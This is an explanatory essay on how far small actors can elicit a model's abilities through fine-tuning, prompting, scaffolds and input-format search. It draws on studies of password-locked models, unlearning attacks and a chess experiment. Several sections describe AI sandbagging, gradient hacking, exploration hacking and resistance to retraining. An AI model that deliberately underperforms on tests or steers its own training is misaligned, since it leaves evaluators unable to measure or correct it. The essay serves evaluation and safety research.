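# How much capability small actors can elicit from a model through fine-tuning and input search

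## What eliciting a capability means, and what a ceiling would be

In AI testing, elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task. The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and continue it, and their performance depends heavily on how people use them. Before releasing such a model, a developer may want to know whether it can find security holes in software or help somebody make a biological weapon. An evaluator writes test problems, tries to get good answers out of the model, and ends with a score, say 40%. But the release decision depends on how well other people will do with the same model once they have it, which nobody has measured.

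Many of those people are small actors: individuals or groups with far less money, computing power and staff than the developer. Some of them could still beat the developer's own score, because there are a great many of them and they have years to try. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, reports numerous cases in which people brought out abilities that had gone unnoticed in a model, sometimes long after its release. The gains can be large. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, cites research in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

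### Ways of getting more out of a model

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. For example, a user can add "work through the problem step by step" to an arithmetic question. A user can also change the input format, which is how the same task information is laid out. A table of blood-test results can go in as one block of text or row by row as a series of chat messages. Input search means trying many prompts or formats, by hand or with a program, and keeping those that score best.

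A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. A simple one for programming runs the code that the model writes, feeds back the error message and lets the model try again. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to the results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares two scaffolds for the same 2026 model, with no retraining, on a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The first scaffold let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. The model scored 62.7% with the first and 98.6% with the second at the highest effort setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% at the low setting. The second scaffold also cost less to run at the highest setting, at $17,332 against $26,098.

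Fine-tuning changes a model by training its weights further on a task. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during the original training, on which the model's behavior depends. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. For example, someone who wants summaries of insurance letters collects a few hundred letters with good summaries, and training on them makes the model more likely to produce similar summaries. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out that SFT does not specify where the examples come from, so its results depend on how good the examples are and how well they cover the task.

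Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a programming task, the score might be 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. Some attempts have to succeed for training to have anything to reinforce.

Both kinds of training can be expensive for a large model. LoRA, a common way to cut the cost, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For example, a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical LoRA set-up adds two thin blocks beside it, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and trains only those 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original count. This is a large part of why small actors can fine-tune models at all.

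### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

Saying that a model "can do" something may mean several different things, which an evaluator needs to distinguish. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a set of informal definitions. Under these, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. Whether it does so can depend on details irrelevant to the task. The paper cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

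A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, if a model translates single words from French to English well when told to imitate a professional translator, the ability was in the model, because the instruction contains no French. A prompt that contains a French-English dictionary is not reasonable, because a model that knows no French could look up each word, and its success would show only that it can use a dictionary. Without the requirement that the prompt be reasonable, any model able to copy text would count as having every capability for which somebody could paste in the answers.

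Where the line falls is a matter of judgment. Ten sample translations in the prompt probably count as reasonable, but ten thousand start to look like a dictionary. Benchmark organizers face the same problem with scaffolds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rules out software that was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings that every customer can switch on. His rule is close to the dictionary rule, but an attacker has no reason to follow either and will paste in a dictionary if one is available. An estimate of harm may therefore have to count what the model and the supplied materials achieve together, even where the model alone contributes little.

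A capability is hidden from someone if the model has it but that person does not know a prompt that brings it out. A capability can therefore be hidden from the model's developer while a hobbyist who happened on the right prompt uses it every day.

These definitions deliberately do not count a model as having an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition covers what someone could exploit by prompting alone, but not what people with access to the weights or a fine-tuning service could easily add.

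Prompting can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model answers well across a representative set of problems under one reasonable prompt, it has the ability, though a single correct answer might be a lucky guess. If it answers badly under fifty prompts, another might still work, and nobody can try every possible prompt. Prompting on its own thus gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, concludes that a statement about a model's capabilities describes only one test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. The audit also cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that on certain tasks requiring many steps of independent work, differences in elicitation changed performance much more than differences between model versions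 did.

### Many attempts at one problem

A score can also understate a model because it usually counts one attempt per problem, while a user can make many. The standard measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

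If a model solves a problem on average once in a hundred tries, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries (pass@k) is 1% for one try, 9.6% for 10, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A single try will therefore usually fail to reveal an ability that someone willing to make 300 tries would almost certainly elicit.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the success rate measured in a small sample into the formula consistently underestimates the true pass@k. If one of ten attempts was right, the formula gives a pass@5 of 41%. The paper's own estimator instead uses the share of possible five-attempt selections from the ten that contain no success. That share is 126 out of 252, so the estimate is 50%. When there are many problems, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) calculates pass@k for each one separately and averages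 only at the end. The order matters because two models with the same average on first attempts can score differently with more. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average stays at 50% however many attempts it gets. If it solves every problem half the time, its average rises from 50% on first attempts to 99.9% with ten.

How much repeated attempts help depends on whether the user can recognize a success. Someone trying to break into a computer system knows when an attack has worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may learn that a step was wrong only after weeks of work. In the laboratory case, pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is closer to the relevant figure.

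Reinforcement learning can turn rare successes into common ones. The usual version penalizes the model for straying from its original behavior. According to Li and Liu, ideal training with this penalty makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For the problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^5, about 148, and raises its probability from 1% to 60%. A hundred attempts with the untrained model would have roughly the same chance of producing at least one right answer. If the model had started at one success in ten million, the same training would have raised its success rate only to about one in 67,000.

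### From a score to a ceiling

A ceiling is a level of performance that a stated group of people, with stated access and budget, will not exceed with a given model. "This model cannot get above 40%" does not state a ceiling, because it doesn't specify who is trying or with what access and budget. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the assumptions behind capability tests, defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance. It seems clearer to separate the attempt to elicit a capability from the bound, since whether the attempt yields a bound is in dispute.

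The methods a person can use depend on their access to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of options. People who can reach a model only through a chat application can vary what they type. Those with access through code can also build scaffolds, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Anyone who can download the weights can train the model however they like, including to remove its safeguards. According to the report, the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so small actors can train fairly recent models this way.

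The number of people trying also matters. If one input format in 200 brings out some ability, an evaluator who tries 20 formats at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. If 500 outsiders try two each, any one of them has a 1% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that person can tell the others. These figures are only illustrative, because real evaluators choose better than at random and real outsiders copy one another's ideas. Still, a large group may be almost certain to exceed a capability level that almost none of its members would exceed alone.

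Since prompting gives only a lower bound, an evaluator who wants a ceiling needs some advantage over the people who will use the model later. Fine-tuning is the obvious candidate, and the usual inference from it has five steps:

1. Choose a sensible input format for the task.
2. Build a set of high-quality example answers and write them in that format.
3. Fine-tune the model on the examples and measure its performance.
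4. Assume that fine-tuning with other formats would have led to about the same performance.
5. Conclude that nobody else is likely to get much better results from the same model for much less money.

The disputed step is the fourth, the assumption about other formats. Evaluators often leave it unstated, and it concerns training runs that nobody has made. A plausible argument for it is that the model learned nearly all of the task in its original training, so fine-tuning only has to connect a particular input layout to an existing ability. That takes far less training than improving the ability itself. A competent fine-tuning run should then climb quickly to the model's existing level and stall there, whatever the format, and the evaluator could learn from one run roughly what all the others would have shown. If this argument is wrong, the score is weak evidence about any format other than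 the one tested.

There are three main views of how far the inference holds. The first is that fine-tuning gives a dependable ceiling as long as good examples are available. Its main support is a set of experiments in which a little training recovered abilities that researchers had locked behind a password. The second is that evaluators must also search over input formats, because in a chess experiment the layout of the moves still affected a model's play after fine-tuning. The third is that a ceiling can hold only for named actors at a named time, because publicly available methods keep improving after the test.

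## The view that fine-tuning gives a dependable ceiling

The case for this view begins with how little text fine-tuning adds to what a model has already read. Suppose a model read two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its original training. An evaluator then fine-tunes it on 512 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them four times. That is about one million tokens, or one for every two million in the original training, which is too little text to teach much chemistry. If the model's chemistry score jumps anyway, it probably knew most of the chemistry already, and the examples only got it to answer in the right way.

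On this view, a model's score should rise steeply with spending at first and then climb very slowly. An evaluator only has to spend enough to reach the slow climb, because improving the abilities themselves would take a budget that small actors do not have.

Researchers can test part of this account by deliberately hiding an ability in a model, so that they know how well the model could do, and then checking whether a little training restores the ability. Training has restored it in most experiments so far, but the exceptions matter to anyone relying on fine-tuning for a ceiling on capability.

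### Why training makes it hard for a model to hold back

A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. For example, it might work out that a good score on a hacking test would delay its release, and so get questions wrong that it could have answered. An evaluator who only prompts such a model may never find out what it can do.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that supervised fine-tuning largely deals with this problem. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, trains the model on the right answers to a random half, and tests it on the rest. Training changes the weights to reduce errors, so if something in the model makes it hold back and answer wrongly, training should weaken it. Because the split was random, the test questions look just like the training questions, so the model has no obvious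 cue for going back to wrong answers.

The argument's main assumption is that the model cannot do gradient hacking, which means behaving in a way that steers its own training. Hubinger's example is a model that commits itself to failing the training task badly if it ever notices that its goals have changed. Any change to its goals would then increase its errors, so training would preserve the goals. To do this, a model would need to predict how training steps affect its own weights. Hubinger thought this so difficult that evaluators could probably trust the test until models were well beyond human ability, except where a model can edit its own weights or keep a lasting record of its commitments.

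Hubinger trusted reinforcement learning (RL) less. RL can only reinforce what the model tries, so a model could hide an ability by never using it, which is known as exploration hacking. For example, evaluators might reward a model for setting up cloud computers and training other models on them. If it never succeeds, they have nothing to reward and may wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. Evaluators can mix in some human demonstrations to get the model started, but they often choose RL because nobody can supply good demonstrations.

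No one has seen a model gradient hack supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence on how hard it would be is indirect. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* looks at attempts to make models resist retraining. One method, TAR, adjusts a model's weights directly so that later fine-tuning will not undo its safety training. Its developers control the data and the training procedure, which a model trying to protect itself would not, yet a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection. A model of roughly human ability, with less control over its weights, probably can't resist training either. The essay limits this conclusion to supervised fine-tuning, and it would not cover a model much more intelligent than the people who designed TAR.

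Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a model's full capability even if the model never resists training. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* replies to Hubinger that a model might need more examples than the evaluator has, or might do better with a strategy that people don't use than by copying them. In the video game Q*bert, for example, an automated search found a bug that gave very high scores without the skills that human players need. Training a model on recordings of expert players would not lead it to that bug. An argument about sandbagging therefore gives a reason to think that training will overcome sandbagging, but it does not show that one set of examples brings out the best the model could do.

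### Hiding an ability behind a password

The most direct test of the view comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who built password-locked models, whose abilities they could switch on and off with a password. Elicitation is usually hard to test because nobody knows the model's true ability. If fine-tuning raises a score from 30% to 45%, the model may or may not have been able to reach 60%. With a password-locked model, researchers can enter the password and see what it can do.

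To make one, they take a fairly strong model and train it on two sets of examples. If x is a problem and y an answer, the training data are

(x, y) with y from a weak model, and (password + x + password, y) with y from a strong model.

The researchers usually make the strong model by tuning a version of the same model for the task. The finished model solves a problem well when the password surrounds it and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop the model from reacting to any odd sentence, the researchers put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", into 80% of the examples with weak answers.

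They did this for four main tasks:

- writing programs, with 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve
- competition mathematics, with 12,500 problems
- explaining the mistake in a faulty program, with 3,726 cases
- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 15,439 questions.

The locked models had about 7 billion weights and came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. The weak model was Pythia-1B for the first three tasks and Pythia-7B for multiple-choice questions. Pythia-1B has about a seventh as many weights as the locked models and is very bad at mathematics. The researchers used separate problems for locking, unlocking and final testing, so a model could not do well by remembering answers from an earlier stage.

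On the mathematics task, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock the model by putting up to ten solved problems in the prompt, using two well-known jailbreaks, and paraphrasing the password. Only the password itself and very close variants helped. An evaluator who relied on the other prompts would have concluded that the model was poor at mathematics.

Fine-tuning without the password worked much better. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. With more demonstrations, the programming and mathematics models came close to their scores with the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that this is because a written solution holds more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorize. A letter from A to D carries at most two bits, far less than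 a solved mathematics problem, which may run to hundreds of words.

Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch, such as algebra, restored performance about as well as demonstrations from all branches did. In a single model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one helped with the other, often even when each subject had its own password. On the multiple-choice questions, the carry-over varied by subject. Still, carry-over is what one would expect if fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stop imitating a weak one. If the demonstrations had been teaching algebra, they should have helped little with geometry and not at all with programming.

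One variation comes close to the disputed assumption about input formats. Instead of using a password, the researchers trained a model to answer well when a problem was in English with standard mathematical notation, and badly when it was in Spanish with plain-text notation. Fine-tuning on a few good examples in the Spanish format was enough to make the model answer well in that format too, and the same method worked with the formats reversed. So fine-tuning can quickly remove a dependence on format that researchers have just trained in, but a dependence that developed during the original training may be harder to remove.

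### When there are rewards but no demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models with reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was whether each answer was right. In expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems once each, then trains on the best 64 answers. They ran 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 attempts. In iterated DPO, the model writes two answers to each problem, and training makes the better one more likely. They ran 12 rounds of 1,100 problems each, for a total of 26,400 answers. A typical reinforcement learning run took about three hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with one hour for supervised fine-tuning.

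Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faulty code, if the locked model was not too weak to begin with. They did worse in mathematics, where a model that imitated Pythia-1B rarely produced a right answer by chance. RL could not recover the ability of a model locked to produce random text.

A model's initial success rate matters in RL because the model needs right answers to learn from. If a locked model gets 1% of problems right, the first 640 attempts should include about six right answers. If it gets one in 100,000 right, a whole run of 32,000 attempts has a 73% chance of containing none. The hidden ability could be equally good in both cases. A failed RL run is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, unless the evaluator knows that the model succeeded at least occasionally during the run.

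RL often reached a high score in fewer steps when Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the model briefly on 16 answers from a mediocre model. This combination is therefore a reasonable option for an evaluator who has poor demonstrations but can check answers reliably, though it needs more care than supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers also tried PPO, a standard RL method, and had difficulty getting it to work at all.

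### Poor demonstrations and training settings

The same experiments show that a fine-tuning score can level off well below what the model can do. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their scores with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. Bad examples alone can therefore produce the plateau that proponents of this view take as a sign that the model has reached its limit.

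This applies to real evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test how much it could help with dangerous weapons and hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The problem also gets worse as models improve, because fewer people can write demonstrations as good as the model's own best work.

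The failure on explaining faulty code was harder to account for, because the demonstrations were good. GPT-4 had inserted the mistakes and written the reference explanations, and the researchers counted a model's explanation as correct if an automatic measure found it close enough in meaning to the reference. Models trained on these references scored far below what they scored with the password. The likely reason is that the strong version had learned the task partly through RL and had found ways of explaining mistakes that suited it better than GPT-4's. When the researchers used the strong version's own answers as demonstrations, the gap nearly closed.

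An evaluator running the first experiment would have had good examples, a proper training run and a score that had stopped rising. Someone else could have beaten that score with better-suited examples and no more training. For the ceiling to be dependable, the examples must therefore be not only good but also ones that the particular model can imitate well, and it is hard to know in advance whether it can.

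The results also depended on training settings. For each task and number of examples, Greenblatt and colleagues tried three numbers of epochs (passes through the examples) and reported the one with the best test score. With a single demonstration, they tried 256, 512 and 1,024 epochs. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times lower for multiple-choice questions than for the other tasks. For DPO, they tried three learning rates and kept the best, because the rate affected the results in ways they could not predict. So the finding that one example is often enough comes from runs with well-chosen settings. Someone who trained on the example for only three epochs might have seen hardly any change.

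This is only a weak objection to the view, because a developer can try several settings. At about an hour per run, a search over 20 combinations would take less than a day on one processor. But it does mean a ceiling has to come from a search over training runs, and a report of a single run should not get much weight.

### How fine-tuning compares with other ways of getting at hidden abilities

*The Elicitation Game* (Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on models with hidden abilities. Activation steering changes the numbers passing through a model while it runs, without changing its weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and writing code. Some models had only a password lock. Others also had circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. In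 *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarize the results. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code, and steering failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then showed that the verdict on steering depended on how one steers. At each layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, h. The usual method adds a fixed amount in some chosen direction v. Le and colleagues instead remove whatever activity the model has in that direction and put in a target value t, taken from the model when it is answering honestly:

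new h = h − (h·v)v + tv.

Adding to the activity in the chosen direction and setting it to a fixed value have different effects, because the lock opens only when the activity passes a threshold. In one small model, the activity was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, and the right answers returned only near +31, about 61% of the way between the two. Adding 30 to the locked value would give +2 and change almost nothing, while setting it to +68 opens the lock every time.

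On eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. This mildly supports the view, because if two very different methods stop at the same level, the model probably sets that limit, not the method. But Le and colleagues got the target value for these models by running them with the password, which a real evaluator would not have. The method also recovered only 44% of the gap on one of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and nothing on a circuit-broken one.

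Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using models that were supposed to have lost an ability altogether. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, and applied eight unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help with weapons. They saved each method's model at eight stages and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They then attacked each with five ways of searching for prompts and six ways of modifying the model itself, including fine-tuning.

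The original model got 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. After one of the most successful unlearning methods, it got 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, while the best attack that modified the model raised it to 66%. Che and colleagues limited their fine-tuning attacks to 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

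TAR, the method from the argument about gradient hacking, was the exception that resisted fine-tuning. Only one of nine attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR models could barely write fluent text, so they had little ability left to protect.

Che and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could use fine-tuning to anticipate prompts that nobody has thought of yet, using the five prompt attacks as stand-ins. For each model they took the better of two fine-tuning runs, one with LoRA and one that changed all the weights. The better run did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tested a private prompt attack from AISI, which most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

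This is some of the best evidence for the view, at least where outsiders can only type prompts and the evaluator can change the weights. In that case, the evaluator tests the model with a stronger method than outsiders can use. Still, one private attack exceeded the estimate on five of 65 models (8%), and thousands of people inventing attacks would probably find more exceptions.

On the original Llama model, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best modification reached only 71%. The difference is small, and the comparison was not quite even, because the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers or general text and the automatic prompt attacks used test questions. But the result suggests that fine-tuning may have a large advantage mainly where someone has suppressed an ability. On an ordinary model, prompts may elicit slightly more than fine-tuning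 does. All 65 models also descend from the same 8-billion-weight model, and others may behave differently.

### Differences between one training run and the next

Two fine-tuning runs with the same model, settings and number of examples can end with very different scores, because the examples themselves may differ, as may the random choices made during training. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) measures how large the differences can be and proposes a method that reduces them.

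Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in the text to another, and a large model has thousands. Niyigaba and colleagues compared models' activity when they were told to answer test questions wrongly with their activity when they answered honestly. When the models were answering wrongly on purpose, the activity of some heads was less closely linked to that of the heads they usually work with. The researchers first switched off the heads that changed most, which raised the scores. They then trained a small number of added weights on only those heads.

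The table shows the MMLU accuracy, in percent, of models instructed to do badly. Each figure is the average of five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Model | Examples | Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 4 | 68.1 ± 9.4 | 71.4 ± 2.8 |
| Mistral-24B | 8 | 69.9 ± 1.8 | 72.2 ± 0.7 |
| Mistral-24B | 16 | 67.9 ± 3.3 | 72.7 ± 1.1 |
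| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 63.6 ± 19.3 | 70.3 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 66.0 ± 13.1 | 69.8 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 73.8 ± 2.0 | 71.5 ± 0.8 |

With four examples, training selected heads gave a higher average than LoRA or fine-tuning all the weights on every model and test, and its results varied less than those of fine-tuning all the weights in all but one comparison. For Qwen3-32B, four runs that reached 72% and one that got stuck at 29% would produce almost exactly the average and standard deviation in the table. In that case, an evaluator who made only the bad run would report a "ceiling" of 29%, and the next person to fine-tune the model would probably exceed it by more than 40 points.

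More examples and more runs mostly remove this variation. With sixteen examples, ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B became steady and slightly overtook the new method on MMLU. On Mistral-24B, it stayed almost five points behind. That gap is a bigger problem for the view than the variation, because repeating ordinary fine-tuning would not have revealed it. The new method trains far fewer weights, so small actors could use it, and an evaluator who tested the model a year earlier would not have known about it.

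Niyigaba and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on two of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, and it did surprisingly badly. On one, fine-tuning all the weights reached 28% and LoRA reached 39%, while putting five solved questions in the prompt reached 58%. On the other, the figures were 18%, 21% and 51%. Training selected heads reached 52% on both.

This seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues, whose locks resisted prompting but not training. Part of the explanation may be the type of question, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock multiple-choice answers. Niyigaba and colleagues used very few examples and drew them from MMLU, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on questions about hazardous knowledge. But these differences make it hard to explain why fine-tuning all the weights reached 58% on the circuit-broken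 version of the first model, where the lock should be stronger. That was twice its score on the plain lock. The outcome of a small fine-tuning run may depend on details that evaluators do not yet understand well. They should at least check that a fine-tuned model beats the same model with a few solved examples in its prompt, and use the higher score if it doesn't.

### Whether artificial hiding resembles natural hiding

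Nearly all this evidence comes from abilities that researchers deliberately hid. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why natural cases could be harder. A password lock can be a simple rule inside the model, such as "answer well if this sentence is present", and training only has to break that rule. A natural failure may depend on many features of the input at once. The strong behavior is also unusually easy to bring out in a locked model, because the researchers trained the model to show it whenever the password appeared. An ability that no recent training has exercised might need many more examples. RL also had an easier task than it might in natural cases, since the weak answers were attempts to imitate the strong ones and so were sometimes right.

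The researchers tested one version of this worry with very small models, of 18 million weights, that learned to apply simple functions to rows of digits. Some learned the task normally and acquired the lock afterwards, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. Learning the lock along with the task therefore made it harder to remove, but not much harder in this toy case. Nobody knows whether the same ratio would hold for a model a thousand times larger.

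There is some evidence that password locks are too fragile to be a good model of real sandbagging. On two of the four main tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on a few *weak* answers improved it slightly, even though those answers did not demonstrate the hidden ability. This effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any disturbance loosens such a lock a little. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study in which one team tried to identify another team's sandbagging models, also reports good results from training. It advises caution, though, because password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back due to their own goals or reasoning.

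Le and colleagues tried to get closer to that case by using RL to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. They varied the wording so that no particular phrase could serve as a password. The model normally answered 85% of questions correctly, but only 4% when the prompt contained a new hint of a test. Setting its internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly recovered 99% of the difference, just as with the password locks. So a simple switch can form without a password in the training data. But the researchers still rewarded the model for this one behavior, which makes a simple switch likely.

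Developers can also build a model with an ability that fine-tuning does not elicit. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which tests whether models report security flaws they have found in code, includes a demonstration of such a model. The model uses a classifier that separates easy cases from hard ones, together with a detector for the password. Ordinary models have no such mechanism, so the demonstration is little evidence of how often the problem will arise, but it does show that fine-tuning does not always reveal what a model can do. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, training is likely to stop sandbagging easily in some domains but unlikely to stop it in others.

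Deliberate hiding is less relevant to small actors. The worry is usually that a model would do better with a prompt, format or set of examples that the developer never thought of, and nobody has trained the model to conceal this. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their results are less informative about such innocent failures than about sandbagging. Innocent failures should be easier to fix because no training has suppressed the capability, but for the same reason there may be no single change that further training could make to recover it.

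The password experiments also use a ceiling that real evaluators cannot, which is the model's score with the password. Fine-tuning counts as successful if it restores that score. But the score comes from one training recipe, with one set of examples and usually one input format, and somebody else might have trained the same model to do better. Recovering all of it is a strong result, because it shows that fine-tuning can elicit what a secret prompt would have elicited. It does not show whether another format would have led to a higher score after training, as happened with the layout of moves in the chess experiment.

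## The view that input formats must be searched too

On this view, a fine-tuning score is a ceiling only for the input format the evaluator trained on. Someone who lays out the same task differently and trains just as hard might do much better. An evaluator who wants a ceiling therefore has to train the model on several formats.

The main evidence comes from *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (Chapman, 2024). Chapman did the work in a research program under Evan Hubinger, whose argument about sandbagging supports the first view. Chess suits the question because the rules determine which moves are legal, and Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, can judge how good the legal moves are. The same game can also be written in several formats that contain the same information.

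The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. It is a chat model, which takes in a conversation and writes the next reply. For comparison, Chapman used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it gets.

### One position in two formats

Chess players record games in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which gives the piece and the square it moves to. One of the study's examples begins like this:

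`1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4`

White has brought out a pawn, the queen and a bishop, while Black has brought out a pawn and a knight. It is Black's turn. White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. If Black makes the natural-looking move of attacking the queen by bringing the other knight to f6, the queen takes on f7 with checkmate.

In the block format, the whole line goes into one message, and the model replies with Black's next move. In the message format, each message contains only one move. The user sends "e4", the reply is "e5", the user sends "Qh5", the reply is "Nc6", and the user sends "Bc4". Chapman filled in the earlier replies from the recorded game, so the model chose only the final reply. Some versions of this format numbered White's moves, and one spelled them out, as in "pawn to e4".

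Both formats contain the same five moves in the same order. A reader of the second only has to skip a couple of lines between moves. A chess player would need a minute or two to get used to it.

Chapman took positions from three collections of games:

- about 6,000 games between people on the website Lichess, with at least 30 minutes for each player
- about 500 games between versions of Stockfish set to five different strengths
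- about 300 games played by ChatGPT 3.5 or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with various prompts.

From each game Chapman picked a random point, no earlier than the third turn, and asked the model for the next move.

The main measure was how often the model gave an illegal move. The second was regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rates the position after the model's move than after Stockfish's own move. If Stockfish's move would keep the game level and the model's move gives away a knight, the regret is roughly the value of a knight. Regret can be calculated only for legal moves, so Chapman compared groups of prompts on the positions where none of them had led to an illegal move. Those were mostly easy positions, in which nearly every prompt led to a good move, so regret probably understates the differences between formats. The rate of illegal moves shows the differences more clearly, but it measures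 whether the model can follow the game more than how well it plays.

### How much the prompt mattered before training

Chapman started with the block format and an instruction to act as a chess tutor and suggest moves at the level of a 2000 Elo player, the chess rating of a strong club player. Neither leaving out the rating nor telling the model that it was playing White made much difference, although the statement about White was false for half the positions.

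Other small changes had large effects. Repeating the instruction after the list of moves made the model much more accurate, while adding three examples of move notation made it much less accurate. This would have been hard to predict, though one example was written incorrectly ("aRxd3#" instead of "Raxd3#"), which may have caused part of the drop. Telling the model that it was playing Black also changed the results a great deal.

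Among the prompts that almost always produced a chess move, legal or not, the best led to illegal moves on about 5% of positions and the worst on just over 25%. The message formats did worse than the block formats on both measures, but at this stage the difference was not clearly distinguishable from the rest of the variation.

The completion model did far better. Chapman gave it an unfinished game record with a made-up heading for a 2024 world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, won by the model's side. Its moves were illegal about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. The best chat prompt led to illegal moves 20 to 50 times as often. When both models made legal moves, Chapman could not confidently tell which model's moves were better.

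### What training changed

Chapman then fine-tuned the chat model on each format with the best-of-N method. The model makes N attempts at each problem, the trainer scores them, and the model trains on the best one. With N at 8, the model would suggest eight moves in the position above. If six allowed the checkmate, one was illegal and one defended the pawn, it would train on the defense. As in reinforcement learning, the model can learn only from moves it already makes some of the time.

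After training, the models fell into two groups by how often they made illegal moves, and the groups matched the two formats exactly. The five block-format models had become similar, so training had largely removed the effects of the tutor's wording, the examples and the repeated instruction. The message-format models still made illegal moves more often and also had higher regret, though the difference in regret was less clear.

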